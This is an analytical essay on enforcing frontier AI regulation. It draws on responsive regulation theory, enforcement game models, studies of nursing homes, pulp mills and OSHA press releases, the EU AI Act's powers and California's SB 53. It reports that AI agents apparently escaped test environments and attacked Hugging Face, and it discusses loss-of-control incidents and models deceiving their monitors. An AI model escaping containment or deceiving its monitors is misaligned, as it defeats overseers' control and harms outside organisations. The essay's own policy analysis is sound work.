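Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because most cases should end there. In their best-known version, the steps above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. Other industries would need different steps, but officials should still use mild measures often and severe ones very rarely.

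Regulators start with persuasion partly because it takes less time and money. An official can clear up a misunderstanding about a form in one phone call, while a lawsuit may take years. Persuasion also preserves goodwill. Many people inside a company want to obey the law, and if the regulator answers their first candid report with a fine, the colleagues who advised silence will seem to have been right. *Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, described how American businesses that inspectors treated as suspects shared less information and contested more citations. A firm that has had a chance to correct a fault is also less able to call a later penalty unfair.

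Some firms will exploit a regulator that can only persuade. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have, as a last resort, a sanction that any firm would fear, and called the ideal regulator a "benign big gun". A regulator that has only the severe sanction is also weak, because no official will close a large company over a late report, and the company knows this. Intermediate sanctions make the threat credible because officials could realistically impose the next one.

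Frequent private contact can make officials too sympathetic to a firm, so Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the officials and join the negotiations.

### Scholz's enforcement game

In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz explained why a firm and a regulator might both keep to such an arrangement. In his game, the firm either complies or evades. The regulator is either flexible, overlooking minor faults and helping the firm correct them, or strict, punishing every violation it can prove. The table uses conventional values for a game of this kind, with the firm's payoff first and the regulator's second.

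| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by evading, whether the regulator is strict (1 instead of 0) or not (5 instead of 3). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the firm does. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The firm's worst outcome is to cooperate and face strict enforcement anyway. Other developers may fear this outcome now that California has cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it.

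Repeated meetings change the incentives. Let T be the temptation payoff of 5, R the reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and P the punishment payoff of 1. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose the regulator stays flexible while the firm complies but becomes strict for ever after a single evasion. A firm that always complies receives

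R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A firm that evades receives T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation therefore holds if the firm values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Ayres and Braithwaite preferred a more forgiving regulator, one that plays "tit for tat" by copying the firm's previous move. This gives the firm another way to cheat, which is to evade in one round, comply in the next while the regulator punishes it, and then repeat the cycle, collecting 5 and 0 in turn. Steady compliance does at least as well as this pattern only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two-thirds, which requires a more patient firm than a regulator that never forgives would need.

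Frontier AI seems well suited to repeated cooperation, since the authorities deal with the same few developers, none of which can close and reopen under another name. Frequent contact also helps because it raises δ, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. For a developer that values a payoff a year away at 40% of the same payoff today, δ is 0.4 with yearly rounds, and cooperation fails. With three-month rounds, δ rises to the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.8, which is above both thresholds.

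But a round can't be shorter than the time the regulator needs to discover a breach and respond. By early December, more than four months after the July attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over it. With six-month rounds, the same developer's δ would be about 0.63, too low for the forgiving regulator.

The race between developers makes cooperation harder still. If a company expects whoever leads next spring to keep the lead, it will value the next few months far above later years. The race also raises the temptation. If T rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, EU commissioner Virkkunen warned that competition was so intense that firms might release products they had not tested enough.

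A regulator can offset part of this with a harsher punishment. Lowering P from 1 to −3 would bring the threshold back to 0.5, even with T at 9. But a harsher punishment would do little to deter a developer that expects the race to end before the enforcement case does. Only a measure that takes effect within weeks would influence that developer.

The simple game also assumes that each side can see what the other did. In practice, an official may mistake an honest error for evasion and punish a cooperative firm, or may never hear about an internal incident and so never respond.

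### Evidence from nursing homes and large firms

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tested these ideas on Australian nursing homes around 1990. Government teams inspected the homes against 31 standards of care, and the researchers interviewed the managers of 410 homes. The researchers then examined whether the homes' compliance was related to what the managers believed and how the inspectors had treated them.

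Braithwaite and Makkai found in 1991 that fear of punishment did little to explain compliance in nursing homes. Homes whose managers expected severe penalties complied no better than others, and managers' belief in the likelihood of detection had only a limited effect. The inspectors' approach seemed to matter more. In 1994, Makkai and Braithwaite reported that compliance had improved by the next inspection, about two years later, where inspectors made their disapproval of poor care clear but treated managers with respect and acknowledged improvements. Compliance worsened where inspectors treated managers as bad people. Inspectors who were merely tolerant did not achieve the improvement either, so the findings support firm persuasion rather than leniency.

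The researchers did not randomly assign inspectors to nursing homes, so other differences between the homes may explain part of the result. Nursing home managers also meet inspectors in person and usually care about their residents. A frontier developer will often respond through its lawyers, who are probably less affected by an inspector's approval or disapproval.

In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker used a survey of large Australian businesses, 999 of which replied, to examine how firms experienced investigations by the country's competition and consumer authority. They tested tit for tat separately from a restorative approach, in which officials try to repair the relationship and convince the firm of the law's purpose.

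A survey of firms found little sign that officials practised tit for tat, though some evidence suggested that doing so would improve firms' conduct. The restorative approach was associated with better attitudes but not better conduct. The firms reported their own behaviour, and a single survey cannot establish causation. Still, officials who judge a dialogue with a developer by how cordial it is could easily mistake goodwill for compliance.

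### The EU's ladder

The AI Act gives the European Commission most of the steps that the pyramid requires. The Commission says its "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks with providers about their practices. It says the AI Office may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What happens if the developer resists |
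|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Discuss documents and suggest improvements | The Commission can send a formal request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It can fine the developer for silence or for misleading answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | It can fine the developer for refusing access |
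| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | It can fine the developer for refusing |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a penalty after hearing the developer | The developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can fine the developer for refusing |

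The Commission need not take these steps in order. A market restriction is legally one of the corrective measures, so it can come before any fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also allows interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission may keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. This power could influence a developer that cares mainly about the next few months.

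The regulation also lets the Commission relent and then escalate again. It can close a case and reopen it if the developer breaks commitments the Commission has made binding or has supplied misleading information. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, since the developer gains from cooperating but cannot keep the case closed with an empty promise.

When evaluating a model, the Commission may demand its source code and weights, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so it cannot see what the evaluators are testing. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

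Using these powers well takes staff and equipment. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported Virkkunen as saying that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission may therefore get access to a model before it can test the model thoroughly.

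### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office spent a year in informal talks with providers before it could compel them to answer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls the Office's approach in that period "very cooperative". Officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies also briefed the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before the public heard of them. One official added that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

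The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama mentions.

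According to Virkkunen, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions, but the spokesman used that figure for both groups together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

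In its safety requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. According to TVN24, it also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work, so even at this formal step it was partly trying to teach firms what it expected.

The companies in the copyright group had never joined the informal talks, so the Commission started with a formal request. Some other developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, as Virkkunen explained in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A firm could apparently avoid a formal request by cooperating early, which is the incentive that the pyramid is supposed to create.

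OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent requests anyway, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is still consistent with responsive regulation if the Office was reacting to the quality of the documents and not simply to the publicity.

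A provider of a general-purpose AI model must answer the Commission's request for information, whatever the letter's title. Some recipients may have wondered whether they had to, because the letter was titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes. A Commission spokesman used similar words in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI *systems*, meaning products built on a model, but the rules for the models themselves contain no such exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and its *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine.

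The Commission continued to gather information in the autumn. Its scientific panel of 60 outside experts, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. In November the Commission asked further questions, which OpenAI and Anthropic answered on the 24th. The Commission can now evaluate their models or ask for corrective measures without opening formal proceedings. To fine either company, it must first send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply, so a fine before 2027 is very unlikely.

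### Whether the Act reaches incidents during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence that would weaken every enforcement step, from persuasion to sanctions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since some lawyers rely on the exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8).

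The Commission's view that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market has some support in Article 2(8). That article exempts only what happens before a model is placed on the market, and it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The Commission would have a better argument if the model was already on the market, because the exemption would no longer apply.

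Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies. In court, the Commission could lose its authority over incidents in testing, where the most serious ones have occurred so far, and a developer's defeat could set a precedent that binds the whole industry. Both sides may therefore prefer binding commitments on containment and monitoring, which would improve safety sooner but leave the law unclear for the next incident.

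### Firms that do not respond and regulators without middle steps

The regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticised the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They doubted that firms always respond to escalation, because a firm's conduct may depend more on its competitors, culture or abilities. For example, a developer that does not know what its own agents are doing cannot correct them just because the regulator issues a sterner warning.

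Baldwin and Black also pointed out that gradual escalation is a poor strategy when the first failure could be catastrophic, and that a regulator may lack the powers, money or political support to escalate. A regulator also can't respond to breaches it doesn't know about. In British fisheries, one of their examples, officials struggled to detect catches that crews had not declared. Unreported incidents inside AI companies are similarly hard to detect.

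The criticism about missing steps applies strongly to California's SB 53. Officials can talk to a developer or the Attorney General can sue it, but the law provides no formal step in between. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order a developer to change anything. The law also lacks the top of the pyramid, because it gives the state no power to restrict a model. When California wanted a court to order changes at OpenAI, it relied on older laws.

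A step between persuasion and sanctions would have suited the dispute over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. A regulator with the power to issue binding notices could have stated how it interpreted the disputed clause and ordered the company to apply that interpretation to its next release. California's Attorney General can state the same interpretation in a letter, but a developer that disagrees can wait to see whether the state sues.

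New York has a few more enforcement options. Besides DIGIT's daily penalty and the higher fines for repeated violations, a general state law lets the Attorney General accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the conduct, instead of suing. In Illinois, the annual audit will give officials a list of deviations to discuss with the developer, and the next audit will help them check whether the developer has corrected those deviations. Neither state's frontier law authorizes officials to order a developer to fix a weak safeguard by a certain date.

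Ayres and Braithwaite were describing the powers a regulator should have, so these gaps do not refute them. Legislators could add a notice that requires a developer to correct a fault within 30 days, followed by an outside expert's review at the developer's expense. Until they do, an Attorney General can obtain similar terms by settling a lawsuit, but must first spend the time and money to bring one.

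Baldwin and Black were also concerned about firms that answer to several regulators at once. In November 2026 the Commission was still questioning OpenAI while California was suing it over the same attack. OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to check every answer to the Commission for anything that could help California in court, so the answers may become less candid. The authorities could reduce this problem by agreeing early which of them will lead on an incident and when the others will act.

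## Legitimacy of the firm and of the regulator

A developer may obey a rule even when the expected penalty is too small to deter it from breaking the rule. It may want the public to see it as responsible, or its staff may accept the regulator's right to make the rule. Scholars use "legitimacy" for both the public's acceptance of a firm and a firm's acceptance of its regulator. A regulator can benefit from a firm's desire for a good reputation even if the firm's managers do not respect the regulator.

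### The firm's legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some group. Because the perception is general, an organisation with a good name can often survive one bad incident. Because it is only a perception, people may approve of an organisation whose conduct they would condemn if they knew about it. Suchman distinguished three kinds:

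- *Pragmatic* legitimacy rests on self-interest. A business that has built its products on a developer's models will want the developer to stay in operation, whatever it thinks of the developer's safety record.
- *Moral* legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation does the right thing. Engineers who refuse to work for a company they consider reckless are making such a judgement.
- *Cognitive* legitimacy exists when people understand an organisation and take it for granted. Few people ask whether banks should exist, even after a banking scandal.

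Frontier developers have many satisfied customers, but people do not yet accept their work without question. Even within the industry, 1,134 people asked the federal government in July 2026 for a way to slow the AI race, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How a need for approval leads to compliance

A firm depends on cooperation that other people can withhold. Customers can leave, engineers can resign and investors can demand better terms. Officials can also use their discretion for or against a company. The broadcaster KQED notes that OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company involved an agreement with California's Attorney General, who later sued the company.

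The loss of approval works like a second penalty in Becker's model. Let S be what the firm loses if people learn of conduct they disapprove of, and q the probability that they learn of it. The firm then has reason to comply if

pF + qS > g.

A $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that could gain $100 million by skipping a test. But if a scandal would cost the developer $500 million and has a 25% chance of happening, the expected loss of $125 million is enough to deter it. Even when skipping a safety measure breaks no law and carries no fine, the developer still has reason to take the measure if it costs less than the expected loss from a scandal.

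A firm that has lost some of the public's trust may do more than the law requires. People who distrust it will not judge it by the wording of a statute, so filing the required documents may not win them back, especially if the incident that alarmed them broke no reporting rule. The firm also cannot expect the benefit of the doubt after another accident, which makes a wide safety margin more valuable. It may also hope that voluntary restraint will discourage legislators from passing stricter rules.

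### Fourteen pulp mills

Pulp mills pollute rivers and often smell bad, so they depend heavily on their neighbours' tolerance. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, studied 14 mills that made bleached pulp with the same technology. Seven were in the American states of Washington and Georgia, four in British Columbia, and three in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers chose some mills for their location and others for their good or mediocre reputation. They held about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, campaigners and others, and obtained pollution data for most mills.

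They concluded that each mill operated under three "licences". The legal licence consists of permits and regulations. The economic licence is what investors, lenders and customers demand, and the social licence is what communities, campaigners and the wider public demand beyond the law. Nobody can enforce the social licence directly, so campaigners have to persuade customers to leave or officials to act.

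Most of the mills did more than their permits required. At nine North American mills, discharges of organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water averaged 38% of the permitted amount. Some of this margin protected the mills from accidental violations, but other spending was not for legal compliance. One mill spent $13 million on legally unnecessary odour control because its neighbours had been making more than 300 complaints a year.

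The researchers compared two mills in the same American state to find out why some mills had better environmental records than others. The mill with an exemplary record stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups monitored the water around it. The mill with the weaker record was the main employer in a remote company town. Both faced the same laws, and the weaker performer apparently had more money, so neither regulation nor a lack of money easily explains the gap. Managers' attitudes mattered as well. At another mill, local groups were considering legal action and opposing a new waste dump, yet the managers refused to deal with them.

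According to *Shades of Green*, the researchers' 2003 book on the same mills, steadily tightening regulatory standards were nevertheless crucial for improving performance across the industry, while social pressure, economic constraints and differences between companies helped explain why some mills improved more than others. A later review, *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025), describes the influence of community pressure as relatively modest. The evidence that the social licence influenced mills is also fairly weak, because the researchers could not measure the pressure on each mill and relied largely on managers' own explanations.

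A paper mill that cut pollution much further than its competitors could end up at a disadvantage. Champion, a paper company, spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and cut the mill's chlorinated emissions far below the level the government eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. Frontier developers face a similar problem when they delay a release for a safety measure that their rivals do not take.

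The study also gives a reason to expect little customer pressure over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners could alarm consumers about chlorine bleaching because the nappies and coffee filters they bought contained dioxin, a toxic by-product. Gunningham and colleagues expected boycotts to be less effective when only the production process causes harm. A model that escapes during testing harms outsiders before it becomes a product, and the developer's paying customers may notice no difference.

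### The regulator's legitimacy

The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed 804 of them again about a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, how likely they thought punishment was, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. People who considered these authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought punishment was. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. People wanted a chance to explain themselves, neutral decisions and respectful treatment, and they cared about these things even when the decision went against them.

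This finding may not extend to corporations. Tyler's respondents described their own minor offences, while a company's directors answer to shareholders and take legal advice before important decisions. Polite treatment by an official is unlikely to persuade a board to forgo a $100 million gain from an early release.

However, a company's decisions depend on many people below the board. Tyler and Steven Blader found in 2005 that employees followed their employer's rules more closely when they considered its procedures fair, and that fairness explained more of their behaviour than monitoring and punishment did. The Australian nursing homes that improved after respectful but firm inspections are more direct evidence of how firms respond to regulators. However, the survey of large Australian businesses linked conciliatory enforcement to better attitudes but not to better conduct. The review of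 the pulp industry credits legitimate institutions and trustful relations between firms and regulators with helping to cut pollution radically, though those firms also had long-term targets and extra time to comply, which may explain some of the cuts.

Fair procedures will probably improve compliance more in reporting than in decisions about whether to delay a release. The engineer who notices an incident and the compliance officer who writes it up have some freedom over how much to investigate and disclose. If they expect officials to treat an honest report as an admission of wrongdoing, they have less reason to be thorough.

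Some of the industry's complaints about SB 53 concern this kind of fairness. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the law could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also wanted more flexibility in the 15-day reporting deadline, because a company may not know all the facts by then. The law partly meets this last objection by letting a developer amend its report later.

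A general right to correct violations would be riskier, because a developer could ignore its duties until an official wrote to it, as many clinical trial sponsors did. To address the complaint about paperwork, legislators could allow extra time to correct an incomplete form but refuse it to a company that knowingly concealed an incident.

Firms also care whether an authority treats their competitors the same way. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for AI, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that spends heavily on compliance will resent this uncertainty, because its rivals may be saving money by not complying.

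### OpenAI's change of position on SB 53

OpenAI first tried to avoid separate obligations under Californian law and then asked California to expand them. It was not listed among the registered opponents of SB 53 in the committee's analysis of September 2025, but a month earlier it had sent Governor Newsom a letter proposing mutual recognition. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, by the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), proposed that developers could comply with state law by signing a framework such as the EU's code of practice or by making a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models. Under this proposal, it could therefore have satisfied California's requirements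 without doing anything more.

Journalists disagree about how to describe this position. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls the later request a change of emphasis, since the letter never named SB 53. What the letter asked for matters more than this omission, because it would have removed most of the law's effect on OpenAI.

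On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, a description that fits the attack almost exactly. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

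| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of standing | Requests that follow bad publicity and address its cause; reluctance to reveal damaging details | A request soon after the attack, about the same kind of conduct; strict limits on an outside investigation |
| A barrier to rivals | Support for duties that burden competitors more than OpenAI | Expensive monitoring that OpenAI had already begun to introduce; an earlier request to exempt small developers |
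| Changed beliefs | Costly precautions before the law requires them; support that continues after attention fades | Delays to training; support for further state laws; a dispute with California over disclosure |

The timing supports the first explanation. The request also risked little, because legislators had only ten days to act on it. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But the attack does not easily explain the whole change. By August OpenAI had already supported the New York and Illinois laws, which are stricter than California's. It called its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard. A company that wants a single national rule has reason to support similar state laws even if its reputation is intact.

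Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers. Smaller companies would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology, while OpenAI was already investing in both. Kimura's industry would benefit from such a requirement, but his point about costs is plausible.

Even so, a monitoring duty with SB 53's revenue threshold would mostly affect companies that can afford it, such as Google and Meta. Lehane had also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies are "in a better position to bear". The duty would hinder rivals much more if it covered every developer that trained a frontier model, so the choice of threshold will help show what OpenAI wants. Neither version would do much to hinder Chinese rivals, which Lehane thought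 unlikely to obey state laws.

Evidence also suggests that OpenAI's leaders had come to take the danger more seriously. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it backed four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The legislature had already finished its work, so OpenAI's support could have influenced only the governor. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed both the assessment bill and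 the auditor bill.

Changed beliefs about risk and a wish to repair its reputation together explain OpenAI's record better than a wish to keep out rivals does. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because either would lead a company to pause training. OpenAI's leaders may think their models are more dangerous than they had assumed and still not want the state to read the company's records. California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of most of its loss-of-control incidents, which would be consistent with both.

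Officials can act on OpenAI's offer without first settling its motive. They can draft the monitoring duty and add a duty to report the findings. Neither The Next Web nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a reporting duty as part of OpenAI's request. If OpenAI supports that text when the legislature has time to pass it, its position will be more credible than a LinkedIn post could make it.

### Approval without better conduct

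A firm can sometimes gain approval without behaving any better. Scherer, Palazzo and Seidl, in *Managing Legitimacy in Complex and Heterogeneous Environments*, describe three strategies for a company whose legitimacy is in doubt: it can adapt to what people expect, manipulate their perceptions, or discuss the matter with its critics. Only adaptation necessarily changes what the company does. In research on carbon emissions, *Legitimacy in the Literature* (2025) distinguishes perceived legitimacy from legitimacy based on a company's conduct, and notes the risk of greenwashing.

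The pulp mills often spent money on whatever their neighbours could see or smell. Managers at one mill discussed installing condensers to remove a plume that was 99.5% water, because passing motorists disliked seeing it. Communities usually put odour first, even where regulators thought it did little environmental harm. A frontier developer might similarly concentrate on embarrassing chatbot answers, which users can share, and neglect a model that deceives its monitors on an internal server.

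The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has the same weakness. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, and their report revealed a great deal. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could therefore gain credit for openness without outside scrutiny of its own management.

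An authority can make it harder for firms to keep up false appearances by giving the public better information. British Columbia published a list of mills with recurring environmental problems, and mill managers told Gunningham and colleagues that the list kept them in compliance because the public was more demanding than the regulators. In New Zealand, mills became more responsive after residents gained the right to challenge their permits. The state frontier laws give the public no such right, and because the incident summaries they require are anonymised, the public cannot use them to learn which developers to distrust.

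### Firms that need little public approval

Public standing matters less to a firm that few people have heard of. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak, though some firms responded to it, and that regulation remained essential. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examined trucking, where many small companies compete fiercely on price and a cleaner lorry costs far more than most of them can recover. Neither social pressure nor managers' respect for the law was enough to make these companies cut their pollution substantially.

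Frontier developers are much more visible, but an owner with firm control of a company can still ignore its critics. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI, Elon Musk's company, would ever slow down voluntarily. This is only a rival's opinion, and xAI did sign the safety chapter of the EU's code. Still, if a company's customers care mainly about price and performance and its owner does not mind bad publicity, exposure does it little harm (S in the formula above is low). A higher chance of exposure will then not change its behaviour much.

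Regulators have to rely on legal powers with such a company, particularly fines that rise with turnover and orders that restrict a model. Binding rules also help companies that do care about their standing. The pulp study found that investors discouraged costly environmental measures unless regulation made competitors spend similar amounts. A developer's board may likewise reject a precaution that delays its next model by a month, but accept it if the law imposes it on every competing developer.

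## Public pressure

A regulator uses public pressure when it gives customers, staff, investors, neighbours or voters the information they need to push a firm to behave better. The demands of these groups make up the firm's social licence. This approach is attractive where the maximum fine is only $1 million, because no statute limits how much a firm can lose from bad publicity. Research on older industries suggests that public pressure can work very well, but mainly when a firm has harmed people it does business with, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

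### Disclosure, naming and watchdogs

Public pressure takes three forms. Compulsory disclosure laws make every firm publish the same kind of information and leave others to judge it, as SB 53 does with transparency reports. Official naming means an authority announces which firms it has caught breaking a rule. Outside watchdogs, such as campaigners, journalists and rival firms, look for violations themselves and alert the authority or the public.

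Political scientists often describe oversight with a metaphor from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, officials search for violations on their own initiative, for instance by inspecting a sample of firms. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help affected people notice violations and complain, and they act when someone does. The paper is about how Congress supervises government agencies. It argues that Congress was not neglecting its duty when it relied on fire alarms, since other people then did most of the watching.

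The annual audit in Illinois checks compliance on a schedule, while outside watchdogs report problems they notice, as the Midas Project did when it complained about OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Watchdogs can report only what they can see, which rarely includes incidents inside a company.

Public pressure must also be backed by someone with the power to act. Researchers who measured the reporting of American clinical trials also ran a public website that named every sponsor with overdue results and estimated the fines the government could have imposed. Compliance still levelled off within months, and the government did not impose the fines. In Britain, by contrast, the chair of a parliamentary committee warned universities and hospital trusts in 2019 that he might summon those that did not improve, and many then posted their missing results. Under the state frontier laws, a watchdog that finds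 a breach depends on the Attorney General to take up the case.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on regulators publicly naming violators comes from American workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts each year inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

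The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first was likely to appear in the news. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate fines just below it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), a working version of the study, Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined one.

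OSHA followed its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces near a firm just below it. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented

0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 violations per inspection,

a fall of 73% from the average of 2.36 near firms just below the cutoff. Johnson found no effect on neighbouring firms in other sectors, and no effect when he repeated the analysis with invented cutoffs. Inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of several workers were also 47% less common near firms just above the cutoff, so the improvement was not confined to paperwork.

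According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), which summarises the final study, one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. In Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020), Johnson explained that inspectors typically visited about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres over the three years after a release, and found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. One release was therefore equivalent to roughly 311 × 0.30/0.48 inspections, or about 194 with these rounded figures. The working paper's figure was only 40 because it counted a much smaller area. The 73% fall is a more direct finding than the comparison with inspections, which is best read as a rough indication of scale.

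Edwin Foulke, who led OSHA before the policy began, told the magazine that too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with reducing injuries. The comparison around the cutoff answers much of this objection, since those other influences should be similar on both sides of the cutoff. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson found that it persisted for three years, the longest period he examined. The first Trump administration later dropped the policy.

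Firms seem to have feared their own workers' reaction. Compliance improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. The effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers, according to Johnson's presentation *Regulation by Shaming* (2022). Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked.

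The effect could be smaller for frontier developers than for these workplaces. OSHA's releases told managers about cases they would otherwise have missed, whereas every developer heard about the attack on Hugging Face within hours of its disclosure. An official announcement would add most when the press has little interest in the violation, such as a late quarterly summary or an evaluation that a developer promised but never ran.

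### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known disclosure programme is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires manufacturing plants that handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical to report how much they release each year. The EPA puts the figures in a public database, but the programme does not require plants to release less.

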